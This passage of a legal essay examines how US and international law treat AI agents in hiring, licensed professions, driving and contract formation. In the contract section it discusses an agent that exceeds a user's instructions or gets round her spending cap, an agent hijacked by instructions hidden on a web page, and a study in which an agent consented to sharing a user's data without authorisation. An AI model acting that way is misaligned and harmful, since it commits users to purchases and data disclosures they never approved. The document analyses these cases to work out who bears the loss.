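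Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and was rejected every time. Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that the rejections often came within minutes, and frequently before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but not the employers. Workday argued that it was not an "employer" of the applicants, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*.

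In July 2024 the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court found it plausible that the customers had delegated to Workday their traditional tasks of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court distinguished this from an employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and filter out everyone over forty. As *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

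The agent in this theory is Workday, a company, so the ruling fits the usual view that software cannot be an agent in law. Whether the company is an agent still depends on what its software does, and the more the program decides, the easier it is to hold the vendor liable. Treating the vendor as the agent also avoids Simon Chesterman's objection to agency law for programs, because injured people still have somebody to sue.

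In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed applicants aged forty and over to join a nationwide group claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. The group includes only people whose applications went through Workday's own AI features. It excludes applicants who were screened out using criteria the employer chose, because Workday's software is then no different from a spreadsheet.

Workday has tried several ways to end or narrow the case. In January 2026, it argued that the age discrimination statute protects employees, but not job applicants, from neutral practices that disproportionately harm older people. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had taken that view. The age claim survived. Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the court's March 6 order on a motion to dismiss parts of the complaint had changed little. In June, Sellers (2026) reported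 in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the judge had refused to dismiss the claims.

The rulings on evidence have favored Workday. In May 2026 the court held that the company's bias tests of one feature were privileged because its lawyers had used the results to give legal advice. In July it held that Workday did not possess its customers' applicant data, which is stored in password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it to access freely. The applicants can sue Workday, but hundreds of employers they have not sued hold much of the evidence.

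On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed the applicants' request to turn the case into a full class action and asked Judge Rita Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday's description of itself as a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge". The class action hearing is on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates or whether Workday was in fact anyone's agent.

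An AI agent would make the court's line harder to draw. Suppose a warehouse company gives a general-purpose agent four hundred applications and tells it to find the five best managers. The company sets no criteria, so the software makes the choice, as Mobley alleges Workday's software did. But the agent's vendor sells it for tasks such as booking travel and preparing tax returns, and never offered to screen job applicants. The vendor could fairly argue that the company had only used a tool and had not delegated hiring to anyone. If the company had instead told the agent to reject anyone without a forklift license, that criterion would clearly be the company's own.

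The warehouse company is liable for discrimination in each of these versions if it has at least fifteen employees. If it has fourteen people and a hundred AI agents, Title VII does not apply to it or to its vendor, because the statute covers an employer's agents only when the employer is large enough. Some state laws apply to smaller employers.

European and international rules on platform work instead require human involvement in certain decisions. The EU directive requires a human being to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, while the ILO Convention requires only "appropriate human involvement" in reviewing such decisions. The EU wording is stronger, but a manager could claim to satisfy it by approving three hundred of an AI agent's recommendations in an afternoon.

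### Union clauses outside film and television

Dockworkers had been bargaining over machines for decades before Hollywood's unions negotiated the best-known clauses on AI. The International Longshoremen's Association represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts. Its 2018 master contract banned fully automated terminals and equipment, and defined "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction". In February 2025, members ratified a contract that runs until September 2030 and keeps a ban on full automation.

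The 2018 definition is easy for employers to meet. If an AI agent plans every container move in a yard and one person at a screen can press a stop button, the yard is arguably not devoid of human interaction. A clause like this rules out a terminal with no people but does little to set how many there must be. Unions that want to keep jobs also need staffing numbers, or a rule like the film directors' requirement that a person perform particular duties.

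American law generally allows such clauses. In 1980 the Supreme Court considered the dockworkers' rules on shipping containers, after containers had eliminated much of the work of loading cargo by hand. It held that a union may bargain to preserve work its members have traditionally done, even after technology has changed how people do it, if the employer has the power to assign that work. A call center that replaces its own staff with an AI agent would normally have that power.

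Some unions have negotiated payments for workers displaced by automation instead of a ban on it. The Culinary Workers Union's 2023 contracts with the large Las Vegas casino companies require up to six months' notice of new technology and severance pay of $2,000 per year of service for workers whose jobs it eliminates. A cook with eight years of service would get $16,000 without having to prove anything about the machine's abilities or legal status, though that amount may not deter a casino that expects to save her wages every year.

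Clauses on notice and human oversight can also be effective. The journalists' union at Politico had negotiated 60 days' notice of new AI tools and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that the company had broken these terms by publishing AI-generated summaries and reports, and did not have to decide whether the software was a journalist to reach that finding.

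### Taxing and counting automated work

Replacing employees with agents also reduces tax revenue. US employers and employees each pay 7.65 percent of most wages toward Social Security and Medicare, but no such tax applies to agents. If the eight claims clerks earned $50,000 each, the government collected $61,200 a year in these taxes on their pay.

A report that Senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025 proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with technology. Such a tax must define what it taxes, and an AI agent is harder to define for this purpose than a factory robot, which has a serial number. South Korea avoided the problem in 2017 by cutting a tax deduction for companies that invest in automation. People often call this the first robot tax, although it only reduced a subsidy.

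Legislators have made more progress on counting the workers that software replaces. Since March 2025, New York's form for reporting mass layoffs has asked employers whether technological innovation or automation was a cause. Bloomberg reported later that year that no employer had ticked the box. Companies have little reason to volunteer the information, and a layoff usually has more than one cause. The insurance firm would not have to file the form, because a layoff of eight people is too small to require notice.

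Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a broader bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, in November 2025. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter on layoffs due to AI and jobs left unfilled because of it. A large company would therefore have to report even if it dismissed no clerks but, because of AI, stopped replacing those who left.

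## Nurses, therapists, teachers and drivers

Labor law mostly leaves employers free to replace a clerk with an AI agent. Employers have less freedom in occupations where a state decides who may do the work or use the title. States license nurses, therapists and drivers, and California sets minimum qualifications for its community college teachers. Most of these rules were written on the assumption that a human would do the work. Legislators have recently made that assumption explicit for nurses, therapists and teachers, but many have dropped it for drivers.

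A law can stop a machine from using an occupation's name, doing the occupation's work, or being advertised as able to do that work. Only a limit on the work itself does much to keep humans in the job, and it is the hardest of the three to draft.

### Nurses and other health professionals

In early 2025 Travis Nelson, a nurse and Oregon legislator, responded to a company offering an AI program for $9 an hour to do work that paid nurses about ten times as much (Jefferson Public Radio, 2025). The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2748* (2025), which became law that June, bars "a nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using eight titles and their abbreviations, including registered nurse, nurse practitioner and certified nursing assistant.

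The list does not include the word "nurse" on its own. Nelson's original bill covered it along with "other similar titles", but an amended version, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Relating to the use of nursing titles* (2025), replaced that phrase with the list. A company can't call its program "Ava, RN", but this law does not stop it from selling "Ava, your AI nurse". The law does not limit tasks either, so the $9 program may keep phoning patients about their medication. Dietz's *HB 2748 Staff Measure Summary* (2025) mentions as background an older rule that a person needs a license to practice nursing in Oregon. That rule might apply to a company whose software does real nursing, but the 2025 law does not settle this.

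Oregon's wording also forbids the machine itself to use the title, but it sets no penalty of its own, and a program can't pay a fine. The state could argue that a company that labels its program "RN" is using the title, because a company is also a nonhuman entity. That argument wouldn't apply to a person who sells the program alone, because the software would be the only nonhuman entity.

California avoided this problem by applying its title laws to the developers and deployers of AI systems. The older laws explicitly applied only to individuals or corporations that misrepresented themselves, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025). Since January 1, 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) has allowed professional boards to enforce those laws against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses a protected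 term in its advertising "or functionality". The word "functionality" covers what a chatbot tells a patient. Each use is a separate violation, so a chatbot that introduces itself as a physician to 10,000 patients could produce 10,000 violations.

The bill also prohibits any term implying that "a natural person" with a license is giving the advice. This clause might not cover an "AI doctor", because nobody would take it for a human, though the older ban on the title could still apply. A chatbot that describes itself as software may give the same advice.

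In September 2026 California went beyond regulating names with AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions reserved to a licensed professional and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' own judgment, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The ban's reach depends mostly on the meaning of "independently". A hospital could have an AI agent assess every patient and a nurse confirm each assessment in a few seconds, then argue that the agent was not acting independently. On the same day, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have protected clinicians from retaliation when they override such a system.

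### Therapists

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, enacted in August 2025, forbids any individual, corporation or entity to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public unless a licensed individual conducts it. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use AI to schedule appointments, process bills and keep notes, but they need the client's written consent before using it on a recorded or transcribed session. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect emotions, even under supervision. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

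It is hard to tell what counts as therapy under the Act, which defines it as services to diagnose, treat "or improve" someone's mental health. A widower who tells a general-purpose chatbot that he can't stop grieving, and gets a helpful answer, has arguably received such a service. The Act exempts self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy", but it is unclear whether a live conversation counts as "material". Will Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute think tank, asked in the Daily Herald whether AI companies could comply by putting disclaimers on their websites. If they can, the Act would in effect ban only advertising chatbots as therapy, because the same conversation would be legal or illegal depending on what the company calls it.

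The Act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, probably to exempt them from its limits on AI. As a side effect, a literal reading would bar psychiatrists from conducting therapy, because the Act allows only licensed professionals to do so. Regulators are unlikely to enforce that reading.

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada as of November 2026. These laws differ more than the word "ban" suggests. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195*, in force since August, a therapist may let an AI system converse with a client only if the therapist takes part in real time. For a company that employs no therapists, the new law only bars the company's advertising, interface and outputs from suggesting that the software provides psychotherapy, is equivalent to a licensed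 therapist, or keeps conversations confidential as a therapist must. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) describes Colorado as prohibiting AI therapy chatbots. That overstates the new law, though older licensing laws may prohibit some of what it allows.

Colorado also exempts wellness tools such as mood trackers and guided journals, provided they do not diagnose or treat a disorder and disclose that they do not replace clinical care. It exempts products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized for behavioral health on the same conditions. Few of these products can qualify, since companies usually seek authorization because their product treats a disorder.

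The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) requires a mental health professional to provide any mental health service that a company offers. Its list of professionals includes peer supporters and unlicensed psychotherapists, so the Act comes closer to requiring a human than to requiring a qualification. A professional may use AI tools if they review and approve the services. The Act does not specify whether a therapist must approve each reply or can approve a chatbot once for use with many clients, a gap that Illinois and Colorado both closed.

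California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 903, by 40 votes to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903*. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that he objected to its breadth, including a requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening results.

### Teachers

In April 2024, the California Legislature's *AB2370* (2024) would have prohibited community colleges from using AI to replace faculty in teaching students. The version that passed only limits who can be a course's "instructor of record", the teacher officially responsible for it, to "a person who meets the minimum qualifications", as quoted by Inside Higher Ed. A 2025 law also requires the colleges' librarians, counselors and several other staff to be people. SB 928 applied both rules to the California State University in August 2026.

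Senator Sabrina Cervantes' *Cervantes' Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced* describes SB 928 as requiring human faculty. The bill's text uses only the word "person", but a company could not meet an ordinary requirement for a master's degree, so the effect is probably the same.

The larger weakness is that a human can hold the post while AI does much of the teaching. Government Technology's *CA to Bar Community Colleges from Replacing Profs With AI* noted that the 2024 bill did not address grading or tutoring, and SB 928 expressly permits AI tools in "providing services" to students. One lecturer could be the instructor of record for 600 students while an AI agent writes the lectures, answers questions and marks the essays. A limit on students per instructor would protect more jobs. The danger lies mostly in the future, since Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State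 faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* reports few examples of the university trying to replace faculty. But Cal State is paying $13 million a year to give its campuses a version of ChatGPT, according to the Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 928* (2026).

| Law | What it restricts | What an AI agent may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, nursing titles (2025) | Eight titles | Any task, under other names |
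| California AB 489 (2025) | Titles and implied licenses, in advertising and conversation | Give health advice as software |
| Illinois, therapy (2025) | The work and the advertising | Schedule, bill, keep notes, draft plans for review |
| Colorado, therapy (2026) | The work, for therapists; the name and advertising, for everyone | Converse with the therapist present; act as a wellness tool |
| Vermont, mental health (2026) | The work and the advertising, for companies | Assist a professional who reviews and approves |
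| California, college teachers (2024–2026) | The post | Tutor, grade and prepare lectures |

### How software became a driver

US safety standards for new cars require manufacturers to place many controls and warning lights where the driver can use or see them. The standards define the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system". In November 2015 Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that writes these standards, how they applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Google suggested that the agency could ignore the rules that mention a driver, treat the software as the driver, or treat the left front seat as the driver's position whoever sat in it.

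NHTSA (2016) replied in February that the driver of Google's car was the self-driving system. Nobody inside could drive the car, so the agency thought it more reasonable to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing ...". This defined the driver by function, whereas the definition had previously depended on where a person sat.

Google did not get everything it wanted. The brake standard requires "a foot control", and NHTSA said it could not remove that requirement by interpretation, even though the software has no feet. The headlight rule, which refers to the driver's "hand or foot", raised the same problem. Other rules require warning lights to be visible to the driver. The agency accepted that they only had to be visible to the software, but it had no test for whether software can detect a light, so it could not confirm that Google complied. Google would need exemptions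 or new rules. NHTSA also limited its answer to the design Google had described and reserved the right to change that answer.

Judge Millett took the Copyright Act's references to widows and children as evidence that an author must be human. NHTSA let software be the driver even though its rules referred to hands and feet, and it left the rules that didn't fit for later amendment. The difference is largely due to the purposes of the two texts. A foot pedal is a means of stopping a car, and software can stop it by another means, whereas the Copyright Act's provisions on heirs are there for the sake of the heirs themselves.

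### An illegal U-turn with nobody at the wheel

The federal letter concerns how companies build cars, while states decide who may drive them and who pays for traffic offenses. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a driverless taxi from Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, make an illegal U-turn. The officers stopped it and remarked that their citation books had no box for a robot. They wrote no ticket because there was nobody to cite.

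In Dallas, police could have cited Waymo. Texas's 2017 statute on automated vehicles treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, whether or not that owner is in the car, and treats the system as licensed. The statute does this only to judge compliance with traffic law. If the taxi had hit a cyclist during the turn, the cyclist would still have to establish liability for the injury under ordinary rules.

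The Texas wording works well for a company that owns both its cars and its software. It is less clear when someone buys a self-driving car for personal use, because the manufacturer may only license the software to the buyer. If so, the manufacturer is the operator. This is sensible, since the buyer can't correct the software, but it depends on the terms of the license.

The same turn in Miami would fall under Florida's 2019 law, which deems the automated driving system itself to be the operator. The rule-breaker is then a program with no money or address, and the deeming clause does not name anyone to pay in its place. But the clause applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and a judge could reasonably hold that a fine requires a person who can pay it, which would be the company. Florida's wording does protect a passenger asleep in the back, who is plainly not the operator. Texas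 law also protects the passenger, and it specifies whom the officer should cite. Arizona's 2021 law combines the two approaches by treating the system as the driver and requiring the company to acknowledge in advance that it can receive the citation.

Since July 2026, an officer in California can send an autonomous vehicle's manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead of a ticket, and the company must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no fixed fine, but the department can restrict or suspend the company's permit. This suits software better than a fine does, because a software fault affects the whole fleet until an engineer corrects it, and a $200 penalty that might teach a human driver would matter little to the company. Texas gained a similar power in 2025, when it began requiring state authorization for commercial vehicles without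 a human driver.

### Why legislators redefined drivers but not nurses

The definitions changed in different ways largely because the old wording obstructed different groups. Google could not certify a car without a driver under standards that assumed one, so the industry needed a new definition before it could sell driverless cars. AI companies could already offer health advice, because rules written for licensed people did not clearly apply to chatbots, so in health care the professions had to ask for a change. Both the car industry and the professions got the wording that obstructed them changed.

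Safety is the official reason for both, and it fits driving better. In its 2015 request, Google cited a White House estimate that human error plays a part in more than 90 percent of crashes, but that figure doesn't measure how well software drives. Texas and Florida changed their laws years before there was much evidence on that question. In 2025 Waymo's researchers reported on 56.7 million miles without a human driver and found about 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. Waymo produced the study itself, but crashes leave police reports and insurance claims that outsiders can check.

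Harm from therapy is harder to trace, because a bad conversation may harm someone months later and nobody files a report. That is a fair reason for legislators to be more cautious, but they also had favorable evidence. In a 2025 Dartmouth trial with 210 adults, symptoms of depression fell by about half among people who used a therapy chatbot whose messages the researchers monitored. Illinois passed its ban later that year, with no exception for chatbots proven safe. Vermont, however, allows FDA-authorized products that a professional prescribes or recommends, which gives companies a reason to run trials.

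Liability only partly explains why the law treats robotaxis and therapy chatbots differently. A robotaxi company owns its fleet, carries insurance and is easy to sue, whereas the maker of a general chatbot can deny that it was providing therapy. But Texas solved this problem for cars with one clause naming a responsible company, and California did much the same for misleading health titles. A legislature could also make a company liable for its therapy chatbot, as a clinic is liable for its therapists.

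Unions and professional associations influenced this legislation. The Service Employees International Union's California branch and the state's medical association sponsored AB 489, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025). The university faculty union and the state labor federation sponsored SB 928, which had no registered opponents. Supporters of the Illinois law listed "protecting the jobs" of therapists among its aims, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025).

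Drivers also had unions, but they were less successful than faculty. The Teamsters backed California bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained human in heavy driverless trucks, and Newsom vetoed both. He signed all three faculty bills. The truck rule would have cost companies a salary for every truck, while the faculty rules let universities keep using their existing software. Newsom also vetoed SB 903, which would have changed how clinics work, despite its near-unanimous support. Illinois is the main exception to this pattern, since its law imposes a real cost on the companies it covers.

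## Signatories and parties to contracts

Most American states adopted laws about 25 years ago under which a program can make or accept an offer and complete a sale with no human watching. The resulting contract binds the person who used the program. The program is not a party, so it has no rights or obligations under the contract. Texas takes a similar approach to robotaxis, treating the owner of the driving software as the vehicle's operator, so a company is responsible for how the software drives.

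This arrangement causes little trouble while programs do what their users want. But an AI agent can also buy something its user never asked for, and then a judge has to decide who loses the money.

### How a program forms a contract

The main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, now called the Uniform Law Commission, drafted for states to adopt. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act leaves ordinary contract law in place. Its main purpose is to stop courts from rejecting contracts and signatures merely because they are electronic.

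The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated tool that independently starts an action or responds to electronic records, wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual". This functional definition covers an AI agent as easily as it covers the drafters' examples, a bookseller's website that confirms orders and a carmaker's computer that orders parts. A user who approves each order before it goes out has placed the order herself.

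An electronic agent is not a person under the Act, which defines "person" as an individual, a company, a government agency or "any other legal or commercial entity". The official comment explains that an electronic agent is a machine and a tool of whoever employs it, even though the last phrase of the definition might seem broad enough to include one.

Under section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". According to the official comment, this includes the acts of the person's electronic agent. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". Contracts normally require an intention to make them, and the drafters reasoned that this intention comes from the programming and use of the machine.

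The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act requires people or companies on both sides of a contract. It defines a transaction as something that occurs between "two or more persons", and section 14 refers to the electronic agents "of the parties". If an AI agent escaped its owner's control and began ordering goods for itself, the seller would have to show that some person was still using it. An owner could create a legal party by setting up a company for the agent.

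Congress passed a parallel statute in 2000, the E-SIGN Act, codified as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. Under the Act, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The federal definition of an electronic agent adds that nobody reviews the action "at the time", so a user who reads her agent's orders the next morning doesn't change their legal character. States that adopted the uniform Act may apply it in place of the federal rules, so the federal condition matters most in New York, which has not adopted it.

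Congress did not define "legally attributable". According to an essay by TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, a Senate committee considering an earlier version of the bill left attribution to existing court-made law. Few people noticed the gap because older programs did what their users intended, such as reordering stock when it fell below a number somebody had entered.

### An order for 1,000 chairs

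Suppose a woman planning a family reunion tells an AI agent to buy 10 folding chairs at up to $50 each. The agent finds chairs at $48 and orders 1,000 of them from a website that accepts orders automatically. The next morning she learns that she has apparently agreed to pay $48,000. Smaller mistakes have already happened. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) recounts how a shopping bot paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs.

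When a woman uses a program to order goods from a seller's website, the order is her act under section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act because she used the program that placed it. The website is an electronic agent too, so the two programs can form the contract under section 14. American sales law generally requires a signed record for goods worth $500 or more, and an order form with her name on it meets this requirement. The official comment to section 9 gives nearly the same example, in which a person's computer issues a purchase order that includes the person's name.

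The buyer can reply from the same comment, which illustrates attribution with an employee who acts "pursuant to authority" and a computer that orders goods "within particular parameters". Neither example covers an order outside those limits. And if intention comes from how someone programs a machine, the buyer's instruction showed that she intended to buy 10 chairs. The seller will answer that contract law goes by what a party appears to agree to, and that the order it received was for 1,000.

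Under Section 9, whose act an order is and what legal effect it has are separate questions. The legal effect depends on the "context and surrounding circumstances" and on other law, so Section 9 doesn't settle this argument.

Even if the contract binds her, she probably won't owe $48,000 unless she accepts the chairs. If she refuses them and the seller resells them all at $45, it can claim the $3 difference on each chair, or $3,000, plus its expenses. A seller with an unlimited supply of chairs could instead claim its lost profit, which would be $10,000 at $10 a chair.

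Under agency law, a human assistant given the same instruction would have had authority to spend $500, but no reasonable assistant would have thought it covered 1,000 chairs. The order would bind her only if something she had said or done led the seller to believe that the assistant could place it, or if she ratified it afterward, for example by keeping the chairs. Otherwise the seller would have to sue the assistant for claiming authority that the assistant did not have.

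A judge could apply these rules to the AI agent only by analogy, because the Restatement treats a program as a tool. The analogy would protect the woman completely but leave the seller with nobody to sue, which is Simon Chesterman's objection to using agency law for programs. Without the analogy, though, someone who employs a careless human has a better defense than someone who uses software that makes the same mistake, and that difference is hard to justify to the person who has to pay.

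The uniform Act's drafters left most errors by an electronic agent to the ordinary law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* sets out the usual American test. A party can undo a contract if her mistake concerned a basic assumption, had a material effect that hurt her, and was not a risk she bore. In addition, either the other party must have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

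The woman can easily show that she assumed she was buying 10 chairs and that the difference hurts her. It is harder to decide whether she bore the risk of the mistake. Stern and Greenwood ask whether it is so well known that agents depart from instructions that customers bear the risk just by using them. If so, no user could rely on the law of mistake, however absurd the order. It would be fairer to look at what she did. If she left off a spending cap that the agent offered, a judge has a good reason to place the risk on her, but that reason no longer applies if she set a $500 cap and the agent found a way around it.

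Whether the seller should suspect an error depends on its business. A shop that mostly supplies households should suspect one if it receives an order for 1,000 chairs for a suburban house, but the same order may be routine for a company that supplies weddings and conferences. In that case, the buyer would have to argue that enforcing the contract is unconscionable, which is difficult when $48 is a fair price.

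Even for a household purchase, a shop can object that no human being saw the order placed by an AI agent. The nearest precedent is *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 decision by Singapore's Court of Appeal about trading programs that exchanged cryptocurrencies at roughly 250 times the market rate. The majority upheld the trades. It asked what the person who programmed the winning side's software had known, because a deterministic program (one that always gives the same output for the same input) does only what its programmer built into it. Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

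The woman probably loses under the majority's approach, because the shop's programmer never thought about family reunions, but she probably wins under Mance's. The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, so a court is free to choose either approach when there is an AI agent on either side of a contract. Mance's question makes more sense in that situation, because nobody wrote the order for 1,000 chairs into the agent's code, and a shop that uses AI to take orders could easily have it flag strange ones.

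Section 10 of the uniform Act lets an individual cancel a transaction that resulted from "an error made by the individual in dealing with the electronic ..." of someone else, if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must promptly notify the other side, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. A seller cannot remove this right by contract. If the woman had typed 1,000 instead of 10 on the shop's own website, and the site had no confirmation screen, she could have canceled the order under this rule.

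But the customer typed 10, and her agent made the mistake. The drafters explain that the paragraph covers only errors by individuals. Stern and Greenwood read it more broadly, as letting a customer reverse a purchase if her agent gave her no way to prevent or correct the error. Their reading would give companies a good reason to build a review step into shopping agents, but it is hard to reconcile with the text. It is strongest if a company runs the agent and the customer mistypes her instruction to it, because she has then made an error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Even then, the remedy requires her to notify whoever received the mistaken record, which would be the company and not the shop.

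The comment gives a closer example, in which a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own system changes the order to 1,000. If both sides had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the change, and only the seller failed to follow it, the buyer could cancel. Similarly, if the shop had agreed to text the woman before accepting any order above 50 chairs and did not, she would have a strong argument for canceling. The shop could reply that section 10 covers only errors in transmission and that her agent had settled on 1,000 before it sent anything. Without such an agreement, she would have to rely on the law of mistake.

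Confirmation screens, which the drafters recommended to sellers, do little to catch an AI agent's mistakes. A human will notice the extra zeros in "1,000 chairs, $48,000," but an agent that has already chosen the mistaken quantity will probably confirm it.

**Software licenses.** The result could differ if the agent had bought 1,000 software licenses in Virginia. The Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000) allows two electronic agents to form a contract, but a court "may grant appropriate relief" if their operations resulted from fraud or "electronic mistake". This provision comes from the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), which covers software and similar products. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted UCITA. The provision does not require proof that the seller should have known, and "appropriate relief" might let a judge reduce the order to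 the 10 licenses the buyer wanted. The Code of Virginia's *Automated transactions* (2000), which would govern the chairs, has no such clause.

### The United Nations model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model statutes for countries to enact. In July 2024 it adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The law applies to any computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". Because of the word "necessary", a system still meets the definition even if a human supervises it. The drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because it might suggest that the system has a will of its own.

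Article 7 attributes a system's action by any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide explains that this is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged by factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. This test is more useful than the American phrase "the act of the person" when a developer, a host and a user could each claim that another was responsible. An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution, so the order for 1,000 chairs is still attributed to the woman.

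Under article 8, which countries may leave out, the seller may not rely on the order if the woman could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. She has a good case against the household shop and a poor one against the event supplier. Under article 8, unlike the American law of mistake, it does not matter whether she bore the risk. Article 8 also has no equivalent of unconscionability, so she always has to prove that the seller knew, or should have known, that she did not expect the order.

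The first condition may become harder to meet as people learn how agents fail. Someone who has read about the $31 eggs can reasonably expect an agent to overspend a little, but hardly to buy a hundred times too much. Under the guide, a judge may consider what the user was told about the system, but also that she may not have understood it. A bigger weakness is that article 8 applies "unless otherwise agreed". A shop could write into its terms that customers are responsible for whatever their agents order, and only consumer protection law would limit such a term.

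| Rule | Household shop | Event supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution alone | She has bought 1,000 chairs | She has bought 1,000 chairs |
| Agency law, by analogy | No contract unless she ratifies it | No contract unless she ratifies it |
| Mistake | She can probably cancel, unless she bore the risk | She probably cannot cancel |
| Error rule, section 10 | No help, because the agent made the error | No help, because the agent made the error |
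| UNCITRAL article 8, where enacted | The shop cannot rely on the order | The supplier can rely on the order |

In 2025 the Commission asked its staff to merge its texts on electronic commerce into one. The staff's outline of the merged text, UNCITRAL (2026), appeared in May 2026. It includes both articles and raises the possibility of applying the attribution rule outside contracts. Government delegations supported further work on it at the summer session, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL*.

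### Whether users should answer for everything

TinyFish describes a 1999 memorandum to the drafters of the uniform Act, which accepted that an agent's operations should count as the user's acts but argued that the user should keep defenses for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The final Act does not list these defenses. The drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset programming, but they foresaw that later programs might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

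Hijacking is the most troubling of these cases for AI agents, because text on a web page can redirect them. If the shop hid an instruction on its page for agents to order 1,000 chairs, ordinary fraud law would protect the woman. If a stranger planted the instruction in a customer review, neither she nor the shop is to blame, but she would have to pay under strict attribution.

Agents also agree to things less visible than a price. According to TinyFish, researchers in a study accepted for a 2026 human-computer interaction conference told an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent also consented to sharing the user's data for personalized advertising because it had concluded that this was required. The user had authorized only the subscription and did not know about the data sharing. An agent that buys through a customer's account may accept the shop's terms for her in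 the same way.

Some scholars would go further and refuse to enforce contracts that electronic agents form. Replying to one of them, Toomey, the newsletter profhoffman (2026) argues that this implies 49 state legislatures got it wrong. It adds that treating the program's act as the user's solves a practical problem by identifying which human is responsible. Toomey would still enforce an agreement in which two humans accept in advance whatever a language model produces. That works for companies that trade with each other every day, but the woman and the chair shop had never dealt with each other.

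The best-known defense of holding users responsible is Ayres and Balkin's *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what a person intended, and AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so those rules might let people escape liability by acting through software. Ayres and Balkin would judge conduct by objective standards instead. They hold responsible the people who design, deploy and use the programs, whom they call the "real parties in interest", rather than the programs themselves. According to TinyFish, they argue that a person who deploys a contracting agent cannot escape liability by pleading ignorance of what it did.

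This argument is convincing against a buyer whose only defense is that she didn't know. It is weaker against the woman with the chairs, whose best argument is that the shop should have noticed, because sellers are also held to an objective standard. A judge could accept everything Ayres and Balkin argue, attribute the order to her, and still release her from the contract because no reasonable shop would have believed that a household wanted 1,000 folding chairs.

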